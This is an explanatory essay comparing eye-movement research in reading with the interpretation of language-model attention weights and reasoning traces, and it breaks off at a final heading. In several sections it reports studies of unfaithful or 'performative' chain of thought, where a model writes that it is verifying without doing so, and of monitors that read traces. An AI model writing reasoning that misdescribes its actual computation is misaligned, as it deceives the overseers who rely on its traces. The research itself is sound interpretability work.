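# When attention patterns and reasoning traces reveal what a neural network computes: lessons from eye movements in reading

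## How eyes move in reading and how a language model allocates attention and text

Eye tracking records where a person looks and for how long. Psychologists have used it to study reading since the early 1900s. Readers cannot take in a whole page at once, so they move their eyes along the text, and the record of those movements shows how long they looked at each word. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce records that look similar. Their attention weights are numbers that show where in a text the model draws information from. Many current models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the final answer. Eye fixations, attention weights and reasoning traces are all allocation signals, which are visible records of where or how long a system spends a limited resource. Researchers in both fields would like to infer from these signals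 what the system is computing.

If a reader's eyes stay on the word "hydrangeas" for 440 milliseconds, longer than on the words around it, the natural explanation is that the word is rare and the reader needs the time to recognise it. Similarly, if a language model has worked out that 2 × 3 + 5 = 11 and writes "let me double-check" before it answers, we would naturally assume it is checking the sum. A guide for labelling sentences in traces, in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025), lists that phrase as an indicator of verification.

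Both explanations need a linking assumption, a stated rule that connects the visible signal to the hidden process. For the reader, this is the eye-mind assumption that time spent looking at a word is time spent processing it. For the model, the assumption is that when its text describes a check, it also performs one.

Either rule can fail. A reader may still be processing the word before the one they are looking at. In language models, *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that about 85–95% of the rechecks by four open models solving competition mathematics merely confirmed the earlier result. That is compatible with real checking, since a careful bookkeeper also finds most sums correct. An experiment in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is more troubling. The researchers altered numbers in the earlier steps of a trace, left a correct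 self-check in place and asked the model for its answer. Both of the following examples contained a verification step, but in one the model gave the right answer, which the check supported, and in the other it gave a wrong answer despite the check.

### Eye movements in reading

When people read, their eyes move along the line in jumps, called saccades, separated by pauses, called fixations. In silent reading of English, an average fixation lasts 225–250 milliseconds and an average saccade covers seven to nine letters, according to Keith Rayner's review, *Eye movements and attention in reading, scene perception, and visual search* (2009). Individual fixations range from 50 milliseconds to 600 or more, and saccades range from one letter to twenty. A saccade takes about 30 milliseconds. Readers see almost nothing during that time, so they take in new text only during fixations, although they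 continue to process what they have already seen during saccades.

Readers have to make these movements because only the centre of the retina, the fovea, gives sharp vision. It covers about 2 degrees of the visual field, or roughly eight letters of ordinary print. The parafovea surrounds it, extending to about 5 degrees on either side of the point of fixation, and gives a blurrier image. Readers can still get some information from a word in the parafovea before their eyes reach it, which researchers call parafoveal preview.

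Skilled readers skip many words. They fixate about 85% of content words (nouns, verbs and the like) but only about 35% of function words such as "the" and "of". They fixate words of two or three letters about a quarter of the time, and words of eight letters or more almost always. About 10–15% of saccades are regressions, which are jumps back to earlier text, mostly to the word just before. Longer regressions tend to occur when the text is hard or the reader is struggling to understand it.

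Because readers so often skip words and fixate others more than once, the average fixation duration is a poor guide to how long any one word took. Researchers therefore use several measures for each word. In an invented record for the sentence "The gardener watered the hydrangeas before noon," the reader's eyes skip the second "the", land on "hydrangeas" for 260 milliseconds, move a few letters along the same word for another 180, go on to "before" for 220, and then return to "hydrangeas" for 200, which is called a regression. The first-fixation duration on "hydrangeas" is 260 milliseconds. Its gaze duration, the sum of all fixations before the eyes first leave the word, is 440. Its total time, which includes the return, is 640. A researcher who reported only total time could not tell early difficulty in recognising the word from a later need to go back to it.

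Rayner calls such measures a "reasonable, though not perfect" estimate of processing time. They rise, as they should, for rare words and for words that are hard to predict from context. But preview lets readers do some of the work on a word before they fixate it, and some of the work continues while they look at later words, an effect known as spillover. The time needed to plan a saccade also complicates the estimate. Locating a target and launching a saccade towards it takes about 175–200 milliseconds, which leaves no more than about 75 milliseconds of an average fixation. This suggests that readers often begin planning to leave a word well before they finish processing it.

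### Attention in a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feedforward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

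Both blocks add their results to the existing vectors instead of overwriting them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and the layers pass information to one another through it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses those probabilities to pick the next token.

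An attention block consists of several attention heads that run side by side. At every position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what a position needs, the key what it has to offer, and the value the information it will pass on. To update a position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every available position (multiply the entries pairwise and add them up) and divides it by the square root of the vectors' length. It then applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results are the attention weights. They lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The head uses them to take a weighted sum:

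output = sum over *j* of (weight of position *j* × value vector of position *j*)

In a small example with invented numbers, the text is "The key turned", each word is one token, and the head is updating the position of "turned". In models that generate text, a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Since "turned" comes last, all three tokens are available. The query at "turned" is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) for "The", (1, 1, 0, 0) for "key" and (1, −1, 1, −1) for "turned". The dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Each vector has four entries, so the head divides the dot products by √4 = 2 and gets scores of 2, 1 and 0.

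| Token | Score | e to the score | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.07, 0.07) |
| key | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (4, 2) | (0.98, 0.49) |
| turned | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (1, −1) | (0.09, −0.09) |
| Sum | | 11.107 | 1.000 | | (1.14, 0.47) |

The head multiplies the sum, (1.14, 0.47), by one more learned matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at "turned".

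Almost everything in the output comes from "key", even though a heat map of these weights would make "The" look like the most important word, with two thirds of the total. The weight on "key" is less than half as large, but its value vector is so much longer that it contributes more than ten times as much. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) therefore warn in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that weights alone don't reflect the magnitude of the vectors they multiply, and describe methods that measure the product instead. The gap between weight and contribution can be extreme in real models. For example, attention sinks are tokens that receive much of the weight but contribute little content.

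### How a model writes a reasoning trace

A language model produces text one token at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. A reasoning model works the same way, but its developers have trained it, largely by rewarding correct final answers, to write a long reasoning trace between opening and closing markers before it answers. The network handles tokens in the trace like tokens in the question. Each one occupies a position and has keys and values in every layer, and attention heads at later positions can draw on it.

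The extra text can help the model compute because a single pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, however hard the problem. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that one pass therefore cannot carry out a search whose length depends on what it finds along the way. Writing out steps can get around this limit because the model can record a partial result and use it in later computation. To multiply 47 by 36, for instance, a model can write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, and then only has to add two numbers that are already in its input. Theoretical work also shows that an idealised transformer allowed to write *t* intermediate tokens can simulate any *t*-step computation by a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer.

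A trace can serve as working space, but it may not do so in a given case. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) sets out three things researchers would have to find before they could treat the written text as the reasoning itself. Changing a relevant step should systematically change the answer. An equally long trace without the meaningful content should help the model less. And the answer should take shape as the text is written, rather than being fixed in the model's hidden states beforehand. The second condition is needed because each additional token gives the model another pass through its layers, so a long trace might improve answers even if nobody could learn anything from its words.

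Some companies publish a summary of the trace in its place, so outsiders often don't see the original. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a summary may leave out the original's hedging, backtracking and self-correction, or make it seem more coherent than it was.

### Measuring the hidden computation

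To test a linking assumption, researchers need evidence about the hidden process that does not come from the signal. In reading, the hidden process is recognising a word, retrieving its meaning and fitting it into the sentence. Eye movements are only a proxy for this. Hessels, Nuthmann and colleagues (2024), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1*, advise researchers to count the extra assumptions they need to get from a theory of the mind to a prediction about the eyes, because in some fields there are many.

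One independent source is electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages at the scalp. It measures the timing of brain activity very precisely but its location imprecisely. A word that fits its context badly produces a larger negative voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after the word appears. An average fixation is much shorter than that, so in ordinary reading the eyes may have moved on before the response peaks. Comprehension tests are cruder. Readers who can answer a question about a sentence must have processed the relevant information, but the test doesn't show when they did.

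A model's hidden computation consists of the sequence of activations, which are the vectors its layers produce, and the causal path from them to the answer. A researcher who has the model's weights can see all the activations, but interpreting them is difficult. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations. A simpler method is forced answering, in which the researcher cuts the reasoning trace off partway, inserts a prompt for the final answer and checks what the model answers.

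Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used both on multiple-choice questions with two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes to predict the model's eventual choice from any initial part of its trace. Probes on a single token's activations did little better than chance, so they used probes that pool information from all the tokens so far. They also had another language model classify, from the words alone, whether each partial trace had reached an answer. If the probe predicts the eventual answer long before this text monitor detects one, then answer commitment (the point after which the answer is readable from the internal state and no longer changes) came earlier than the text suggests.

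Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces show the contrast. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave over 90% to one option from the start. Its reading did not change while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about the output of a line of Python code, the probe gave the highest rating to the answer that would be right in Python 2 until the model wrote about the differences in Python 3. The text and the probe's reading then changed at around the same time.

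*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tracked the probability of the committed answer through 1,704 steps that it classes as confabulated, across 314 traces, and the answer never changed. The paper argues that genuine verification would have overturned at least a few answers. This is fair for the whole set, but a genuine check that finds no mistake also leaves the probability flat, so we can conclude little about any single step.

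Probes can also score well without revealing much about a model's reasoning. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a model's analysis of computer code contained particular reasoning steps. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a classifier that saw only the text did about as well, so the probes may have picked up little more than the words the model had just processed. To find out whether the model used the information, the researchers had to intervene. They took the direction in activation space that one probe relied on and replaced the model's activity along it with an average value. The model's verdict on the code changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for randomly chosen directions. The difference is suggestive but only borderline statistically significant.

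Another intervention, activation patching, copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. If the model's answer changes from "Italy" to "France", the patched component carried information that affected the answer. The method can mislead when the copied activation puts the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce, or when other components compensate for the change. Reading researchers have no equally precise method, because they can alter the text but cannot copy one reader's brain state into another.

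### How gaze, attention weights and traces differ

A reader has one gaze in the sense that the two eyes are rarely on different words, though they rest on different letters up to 40–50% of the time. Attention can also run slightly ahead of the eyes, though in Rayner's view it mostly either coincides with them or leads them to the next target. GPT-3 (2020) has no single equivalent of a reader's gaze. It has 96 layers with 96 heads in each, which makes 9,216 separate sets of attention weights for every token. Averaging them produces a single pattern that doesn't correspond to any step of the computation.

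A reader goes through the words more or less in order and can spend longer on a hard one. A transformer instead processes all positions of a prompt at once, and each passes through the same number of layers whether it is hard or easy, so an attention weight has a size but no duration. A model comes closest to spending longer on something when it generates a longer reasoning trace.

A reader sees clearly only the text that falls on the fovea during a fixation, whereas an attention head can draw on a distant token as directly as on a neighbouring one. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) lists this property among the main advantages of the design. A fixation affects understanding only through what it lets the reader see, but an attention weight is a term in the model's calculation. Changing the weight changes the head's output unless the value vectors happen to cancel, although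 the model's answer may well stay the same.

The trace differs most from a fixation because it is both working space and a report in words. The model can write in a trace that it checked a result when it did not, whereas a fixation makes no claim that could be false. A better human counterpart would be the scratch paper a student hands in with an exam, which the student may have used to find the answer or filled in afterwards for the examiner.

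### Four properties of a reasoning trace

Because a trace does two jobs, people who call one "good" or "transparent" can mean different things. A trace is faithful when it reflects the information and steps that produced the answer. Li and colleagues require that the activations encode the content of the step and that this encoding help cause the output. No one can yet check this fully for a large model, because no one can translate all of its internal computation into steps of reasoning.

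A step is load-bearing when changing it would change the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, test this by altering one step, deleting everything after it and making the model continue. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, altering numbers led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on grade-school problems and 64.5% on a harder set of multistep arithmetic problems. The test measures whether the text affects the answer, whereas faithfulness is whether the text accurately describes the model's internal computation. A model could reach an answer internally and then describe accurately how it did so. Altering that description would not change the answer, so the trace would be faithful without being load-bearing. A model could also write down a false reason and then rely on it in later steps, which would make the reason load-bearing but unfaithful.

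A reasoning trace is legible if a person can follow it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model score legibility from 0 to 4. They separately score coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Five leading models of the time got at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and 95% for coverage on hard problems that they had solved. But confused or irrelevant reasoning can get full marks for legibility if a person can follow it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a more practical test, measuring how well a weaker model can finish the job from a partial trace. Legibility can rise together with faithfulness, the degree to which a model really uses its stated reasoning. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via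 Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training only for faithfulness raised legibility scores by 1.5 points on average, and training only for correct answers lowered them by 2.1.

Finally, a monitor is a person or program that reads a trace to detect something such as an error or an attempt to cheat. How useful the trace is depends on the monitor as much as on the trace. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines the benefit as an uplift, which is the monitor's accuracy when it sees the prompt and the trace minus its accuracy with the prompt alone. A monitor may judge poorly even when it sees much more than the trace. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, and asked whether DeepSeek-14B's security analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury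 was right 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have been right 53% of the time. Two humans who judged the same analyses agreed with each other moderately well, so it was possible to judge them with some consistency.

In their other study, a monitor correctly identified the cases in which a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well. If we measured only how much better the monitor did than one given the prompt alone, we would attribute that success to the reasoning trace. A fair test of a trace therefore also needs a comparison with a monitor that is given the answer but not the reasoning.

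## The eye-mind assumption and the conditions under which it holds

In 1980 the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter published a theory of reading based on eye movements. It has two central assumptions. The eye-mind assumption is that readers process only the word they are fixating. The immediacy assumption is that they attempt all the processing of a word as soon as they reach it, including recognising it, choosing a meaning, giving it a role in the sentence and relating it to the earlier text. If both assumptions are true, the time a reader spends looking at a word is the time it takes to process.

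Just and Carpenter (1976) described an earlier, more general form of the eye-mind assumption in *The role of eye-fixation research in cognitive psychology*. They proposed that researchers could build models of thinking from fixations if "the eye fixates the referent of the symbol being operated on". For instance, someone comparing a sentence with a picture would look at the part of the picture that the current word refers to.

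Immediacy is a substantial claim, because readers could instead store several words and interpret them together at the end of a clause. Just, Carpenter and Woolley (1982), in *Paradigms and Processes in Reading Comprehension*, give the example "The old train the young." People who have heard only the first three words have already picked meanings for "old" and "train". They usually have to revise those meanings when they hear the rest, which they would not have to do if they had waited for the whole sentence before interpreting it.

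The data came from 14 undergraduates who read 15 passages from the science and technology pages of *Newsweek* and *Time*. The passages were about 140 words long, according to Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter's *Real Reading Behavior*, and one explained how flywheels store energy. The researchers averaged the gaze duration on each word across the 14 readers, then used multiple regression to estimate how many milliseconds each property of a word added when the other properties stayed the same. Each additional syllable added 52 milliseconds, and each step on a logarithmic scale of rarity added 53. With 17 such properties, the regression accounted for 72% of the variance in average gaze duration. A word's length and frequency had almost no effect on the gaze duration of the next word, which the researchers took as support for immediacy.

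### What the gaze durations could not show

In *Regression analyses as a tool for studying reading processes*, Kliegl, Olson and Davidson (1982) objected that much of this result could come from the limits of eyesight. If the eyes land near one end of a long word, the reader often needs another fixation to see the letters at the other end. The second fixation nearly doubles the gaze duration, even if the word is easy to understand. Readers can also identify a short word without looking at it directly, but Just and Carpenter's method recorded a processing time of zero for words that readers skipped.

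Kliegl ran a simulation that scattered fixations semi-randomly over a text, using realistic saccade lengths but no information about the words. Long words still received more gaze time because they take up more space. The correlation between word length and gaze duration was 0.47 when he averaged two simulated readers and 0.77 when he averaged eight. Averaging over 14 real readers would therefore produce a large length effect even if nobody's eyes responded to language. Kliegl and his co-authors argued that researchers should compare their results with such a simulation rather than with zero.

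They also recorded six people reading the opening of Albert Camus's novel *The Plague* and analyzed 1,192 words of it. Long words tend to be rare, so the regression could not separate the effects of length and frequency. When the researchers entered the number of syllables first, it accounted for 32% of the variance and frequency added 12%. When they entered frequency first, it accounted for 33% and syllables added only 5%. When they measured length in letters instead of syllables, it accounted for even more of the variance, 45%, and frequency added 3%.

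With letter counts, the full model accounted for 49% of the variance in gaze duration. This fell to 16% when the researchers excluded the words each reader had skipped, and to 5% when they kept only the words each reader had fixated exactly once. Most of the variation in gaze duration therefore came from whether and how often people fixated a word, and little came from the length of individual fixations.

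The number of fixations can still reflect thinking, since a reader may look twice at a word because it is hard to recognise. Kliegl and colleagues accept this, and in their own data word frequency affected the number of fixations even among words of similar length. They also note that *The Plague* contained few unfamiliar words, while Just and Carpenter's students read about thermoluminescence and staphylococci and had a memory test after each passage. Their critique shows that the original analysis couldn't separate the effects of seeing and understanding on eye movements, but not that understanding has no effect.

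Just and colleagues also had students read the same passages one word at a time, pressing a button to reveal each word and hide the last. The students could not skip a word or land at a poor spot within one. Reading times still rose with word length and rarity, but both effects were about half as large as in the eye-tracking data. We would expect roughly this result if skipping and repeated fixations had inflated the original figures. However, the button task was also much slower, at 462 milliseconds per word instead of 239, which could have changed how people read.

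### Premises of the inference

Just and Carpenter's two assumptions and their use of gaze duration as a measure together give four premises, about place, time, completeness and amount. Interpreting attention weights and reasoning traces requires matching premises, plus one more for traces because they consist of statements.

| Premise | Fixations | Attention weights | Reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|
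| Place | The reader is processing the word they are fixating. | The head is drawing on information about the token that receives the weight. | The model is working on the step it is writing about. |
| Time | The reader processes a word while looking at it, not before or after. | The model uses the information at the layer where the weight occurs. | The model carries out a step as it writes it. |
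| Completeness | The reader processes no word without fixating it. | No important information reaches the answer by a route that the weights leave out. | The trace contains every step the answer depends on. |
| Amount | A longer gaze means more processing. | A larger weight means a larger contribution. | A longer passage means more computation on that step. |
| Content | – | – | What the text states about the computation is true. |

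The eye-mind assumption supplies the premise about place, and immediacy supplies most of the premise about time. The completeness premise was doubtful from the start, because the students in the 1980 study fixated 83% of content words but only 39% of function words, and they presumably understood sentences containing "the" and "of". Thibadeau and colleagues built a computer model of reading in which the eye waits until the current word has been processed. To let the eye skip common function words, they had to add a special rule, which they described as a "dis-coordination" of eye and mind.

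For attention weights, place is hard to establish because, after the first layer, the vector at a token's position also contains information that earlier heads moved there from other tokens. In "The key turned", a head in a later layer could put most of its weight on "key" and retrieve information about "The". A weight has no duration, so time has to mean depth in the network. The premise about amount failed in the previous section's example, where "The" had the largest weight but "key" made the largest contribution.

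A reasoning trace can be right about place and time (which item the model is processing, and when) but wrong about content (what the model is doing with that item). Suppose a model writes "checking: 14 × 3 = 42". It may well be processing that product at that moment, but if it is copying the number from an earlier line, the word "checking" misdescribes what it is doing.

### Evidence that word processing controls the eyes

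Regression on ordinary text can't easily separate the effects of a word's rarity and its length, but an experimenter can choose the words. Inhoff and Rayner (1986), in *Parafoveal word processing during eye fixations in reading*, put either a common or a rare target word into sentences and matched the two sets of words on length and several other properties. In a more recent experiment, *Saccades are locked to the phase of alpha oscillations during natural reading*, 38 people read 228 sentences whose target words were all unpredictable and either common or rare. First fixations were longer on the rare words, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

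Word frequency also affects whether people look at a word at all. In *Effects of Spatial Frequencies on Word Identification by Fast and Slow Readers*, people skipped 10.1% of common words and 7.1% of rare ones. They made an average of 1.2 fixations on common words and 1.4 on rare ones before moving on. Fast and slow readers showed similar effects.

The influence begins early in a fixation. Researchers can plot the share of fixations still in progress at each moment after they start, with one curve for common words and one for rare words. The curves separate once word frequency starts to affect when the eyes leave. In the normal reading condition of *Lexical word processing is unaffected by rapid invisible frequency tagging in reading*, they separated at about 137 milliseconds.

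Fast priming gives more direct evidence, because the experimenter changes the word during the fixation. *The time course of phonological, semantic, and orthographic coding in reading* (Lee, Rayner and Pollatsek, 1999) describes the method. A computer tracks the reader's eyes and shows a prime word when they land on the target location, then replaces it with the target word after a few hundredths of a second. In *Word frequency in fast priming*, Schad, Risse and colleagues (2014) varied how common the prime was. Single fixations on the target were longer after a rare prime, even though the primes were visible for an average of only 32 milliseconds, about an eighth of a normal fixation. The result supports cognitive control of the eyes, but it also shows that the duration of a fixation can depend on a word that is no longer there.

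*Return sweeps in reading* describes experiments by Michael Dambacher and colleagues in which letter masks covered each word for a short time after the eyes arrived. Fixations lengthened by almost exactly the delay, so the eyes usually stayed until the word appeared. The exception was a group of early saccades from poor landing positions, which the delay did not postpone. Theories that give language little or no control over fixation durations may be right about these early saccades, but they have difficulty explaining why the delay postponed the others.

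### The same text with a different task

The link between word frequency and fixation time depends on what people are trying to do. In 1996 Keith Rayner and Gary Raney compared people reading a text with people searching it for a target word. Rayner and Martin Fischer ran a similar comparison that year, with "zebra" as the target. Searchers made shorter fixations than readers on the same words, and the frequency effect disappeared, so a longer fixation no longer indicated a rarer word.

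This makes sense if searchers do less with each word. To decide that "hydrangeas" is not "zebra", someone only needs to notice its length or a few of its letters. A researcher who didn't know the instructions could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the record of fixations.

Rayner and Fischer also asked people to pretend to read text in which every letter had become a z, so that "The cat, black as soot" turned into "Zzz zzz, zzzzz zz zzzz". People's eyes move along such lines much as they do in reading. This is weak evidence for the conclusion some researchers have drawn from it, that vision and the control of eye muscles are enough to explain eye movements in reading and that language is not the main cause. Two tasks can produce similar fixations for different reasons, and the frequency effect occurs only in real reading. Reichle, Pollatsek and Rayner (2012), in *Using E-Z Reader to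 Simulate Eye Movements in Nonreading Tasks*, propose instead that the eyes generally move on when processing is good enough for the task, and that the standard varies by task.

### E-Z Reader

To turn that proposal into predictions, researchers need to specify which mental event makes the eyes leave a word. It can't be the completion of all processing, because planning a saccade takes up most of a fixation. In *Neurophysiological constraints on the eye-mind link*, Reichle and Reingold (2013) reviewed measurements of the brain's electrical and magnetic activity. On average, the first signs of word recognition came 148 milliseconds after the word appeared. In a 240-millisecond fixation, that leaves 92 milliseconds to plan and launch a saccade, less than the 125–200 milliseconds this takes.

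E-Z Reader, a computer model that Reichle, Pollatsek, Rayner and others have developed since 1998, deals with this by dividing word recognition into two stages and letting the reader start on a word before fixating it. Attention is separate from gaze in the model and moves strictly from one word to the next. When attention reaches a word, the following steps occur:

1. The familiarity check, L1, is a quick assessment that the reader is about to recognise the word. When it ends, the brain starts to plan a saccade to the next word.
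2. Lexical access, L2, retrieves the word's meaning. It runs while the saccade is still in preparation.
3. When L2 ends, attention shifts to the next word. The shift, A, takes 25 milliseconds, and L1 can then begin there although the eyes have not moved.
4. Saccade planning has a stage called M1, lasting 125 milliseconds, in which the reader can still cancel the movement, and then a stage called M2, lasting 25, in which it is too late. The eyes move when M2 ends.

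The model skips the next word by cancelling the planned saccade to it. If L1 on that word finishes while M1 is still running, the model prepares a saccade to the following word instead. L1 takes less time on easy words, so the model skips them more often, as people do.

The average duration of L1, in milliseconds, depends on the word's frequency per million words of text and on its predictability, which is the proportion of people who guess the word when they see only the text before it:

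t(L1) = 104 − 3.5 × ln(frequency) − 39 × predictability

This applies when the reader has not guessed the word outright. With a probability equal to the predictability, the reader does guess it and L1 takes no time. L2 still does, because the reader has to retrieve the meaning either way. Its average duration is 0.34 times the value given by the formula above:

t(L2) = 0.34 × t(L1)

For an unpredictable word that occurs once per million words, the logarithm is zero, so L1 takes 104 milliseconds and L2 takes about 35. For an unpredictable word that occurs 1,000 times per million, ln(1,000) is about 6.9. L1 therefore takes about 80 milliseconds and L2 about 27. Starting the clock when L1 begins gives these timelines:

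| Event | Rare word | Common word |
|---|---|---|
| L1 ends and saccade planning begins | 104 ms | 80 ms |
| L2 ends and attention begins to shift | 139 ms | 107 ms |
| Attention reaches the next word | 164 ms | 132 ms |
| The eyes leave | 254 ms | 230 ms |
| Time left for preview | 90 ms | 98 ms |

The eyes leave the common word 24 milliseconds sooner, which is the frequency effect. These totals differ from fixation durations because readers normally begin L1 during the previous fixation, and blurred vision slows L1.

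Preview occurs because attention moves before the eyes do. Saccade planning takes 150 milliseconds from the end of L1. The reader spends part of that time finishing L2 and shifting attention, and the rest is available for the next word:

preview time = 150 − t(L2) − 25

This gives 90 milliseconds after the rare word and 98 after the common one, so in a 240-millisecond fixation the reader would be attending to the next word for more than a third of the time. The strict eye-mind assumption is therefore false in E-Z Reader, even though word recognition controls when the eyes move. Preview also solves the timing problem. Reichle and Reingold calculate that if a reader has processed most of a word in preview and needs only 25 more milliseconds of lexical processing after fixating it, about 124 milliseconds remain for the saccade.

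The same subtraction produces spillover. A hard word has a longer L2, which leaves less time to preview the next word, so the reader has more left to do on arriving there. In this example the reader loses 8 milliseconds of preview, but the next fixation lengthens by less than that because L1 runs more slowly away from the centre of vision. E-Z Reader multiplies the duration of L1 by 1.15 raised to the power of the average distance, in characters, between the point of fixation and the word's letters. At an average distance of seven characters, L1 takes 1.15⁷ ≈ 2.7 times as long as it would at the centre, so 8 milliseconds of preview accomplish as much as about 3 milliseconds there.

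These predictions depend on the two stages. If completing lexical access triggered both the attention shift and the saccade, attention would always arrive 25 milliseconds later and the eyes would always leave after 150. Readers would then get 125 milliseconds of preview after every word, however hard the word was. A model of this kind fitted the data on preview much less well than E-Z Reader did.

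The model can also separate two causes of a long fixation. In an experiment by Eyal Reingold and Rayner, printing a word faintly lengthened fixations on that word but not on the next one, whereas a rare word can affect both. In E-Z Reader, poor print slows L1 but not L2, so the preview time stays the same. Readers may spend equally long on a faint word and a rare one, so we would also have to look at the next fixation to find out whether they had trouble seeing the word or retrieving its meaning.

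### Fitting the model to reading and search

Reichle and colleagues used E-Z Reader to simulate Rayner and Fischer's experiment, adjusting several parameters to fit the reading and search data. For reading, the starting value of L1 was 162 milliseconds, and L2 took 0.97 times as long as L1. For search, the starting value was 39 milliseconds, word frequency had no effect on L1, and L2 was zero. Identifying a rare, unpredictable three-letter word took 385 milliseconds in simulated reading and 93 in simulated search, the latter including 50 for the signal to travel from the eye to the brain. The predictions differed from the observed averages by a mean of 1.2 milliseconds for search and 16 for reading, where the model's gaze durations for rare words were too short.

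The E-Z Reader model can describe both reading and search, and it offers a useful account of how they differ. Readers retrieve a word's meaning before moving on, while searchers move on as soon as they can reject it as the target. But the researchers chose the model's parameter values after seeing the results, so the close fit shows that the model can reproduce the search data, not that anyone could have predicted them.

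The numbers for reading raise a further problem. With a starting value of 162 and an L2 almost as long as L1, the preview formula gives about 18 milliseconds after the common word in our example. After the rare word it gives −32, so the eyes would reach the next word before attention did. The standard settings, which come from a different set of sentences and readers, gave 98 and 90. Reichle and his co-authors plausibly attribute the change to those differences, but the change still means that a good fit to fixation durations doesn't establish how much of a fixation the reader spends on the next word.

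Higher-level understanding is a weaker part of E-Z Reader. People slow down at "carrot" in "John used a pump to inflate the large carrot for dinner" and then often look back. The model includes an integration stage after L2 that can fail and send the eyes back, but the stage's average duration is fixed at 25 milliseconds and its chance of failing outright is fixed at 1%. Nothing in the model represents why inflating a carrot is odd. *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* describes not accounting for higher-level language processing as a widely acknowledged shortcoming of both E-Z Reader and its main rival, SWIFT.

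### Models in which readers process several words at once

In SWIFT, readers process several words in parallel, fastest at the point of fixation and more slowly further away. Each word has an activation that rises during early processing and falls to zero once the reader has identified it. The most active words are the most likely targets for the next saccade, so if the next word is easy and the one after it is hard, the eyes may go straight to the hard one. If the reader passes a word without fully identifying it, the word can stay active and trigger a regression.

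The models also differ in what triggers a saccade. In E-Z Reader, the saccade starts when L1 is complete. In SWIFT, a random timer starts it, and difficulty with the fixated word delays it. Both models therefore predict longer fixations on rare words, so we can't use the frequency effect to tell which is right.

A better test is whether the difficulty of the next word affects the current fixation. In E-Z Reader it shouldn't, because attention reaches the next word only after the reader has begun to plan the saccade. Henderson and Ferreira (1993), in *Eye Movement Control During Reading*, found no effect of the next word's frequency, or of its length, frequency and word class combined. The experiment with 38 readers found none either. Zang (2019), in *New Perspectives on Serialism and Parallelism in Oculomotor Control During Reading*, notes that some studies do find such effects, but that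 the effects are fairly weak and come mainly from large collections of ordinary reading data rather than controlled experiments. In such data, the properties of neighbouring words are correlated, which is the problem Kliegl and his co-authors raised in 1982.

The missing effect is evidence against some parallel models but not all. In the standard version of SWIFT, the reader processes neighbouring words too, but only the fixated word can delay the timer. OB1-Reader, a newer model in which readers can identify words within a five-word window, predicts that a common next word will lengthen the current fixation, because words that are active at the same time inhibit one another. An experiment that finds no difference may therefore rule out one way the next word could affect eye movements without ruling out parallel processing.

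*Predictive modeling of parafoveal information processing during reading* (Seelig, Risse and Engbert, 2021) tested SWIFT more strictly. The researchers fitted the model's parameters to normal reading alone, then used it to predict the results of an experiment in which a computer replaced the upcoming word as the eyes moved to it. People's next fixation was about 25 milliseconds longer when the replaced word had been rare than when it had been common, with a margin of error of about 23 milliseconds. Standard SWIFT predicted almost no difference. When the researchers changed the model so that the upcoming word could also delay the timer, it predicted a difference of 12–14 milliseconds. This was still too small, but they learned from the standard version's failure which connection was missing, which they could not have learned by fitting the model to all the conditions at once.

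A more basic uncertainty is what counts as one word. English allows "lifestyle", "life-style" and "life style". Finnish writes "snowball fight" as one word, *lumipallosota*, and Chinese has no spaces between words. Zang suggests that readers may process some multiword units as a whole. Someone who processed these units one at a time would seem to be reading words in parallel if a researcher counted each word separately.

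Researchers can draw some conclusions before the dispute is settled. In both E-Z Reader and SWIFT, if people reading for meaning fixate rare words longer than common words of the same length, the extra time reflects difficulty with the rare words. But it doesn't show that a reader processed only the fixated word during that time, since in both models the reader can process other words too. The models differ on when the reader starts on the next word, and the fixation alone doesn't show when that happens.

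### What a linking model for AI would need to specify

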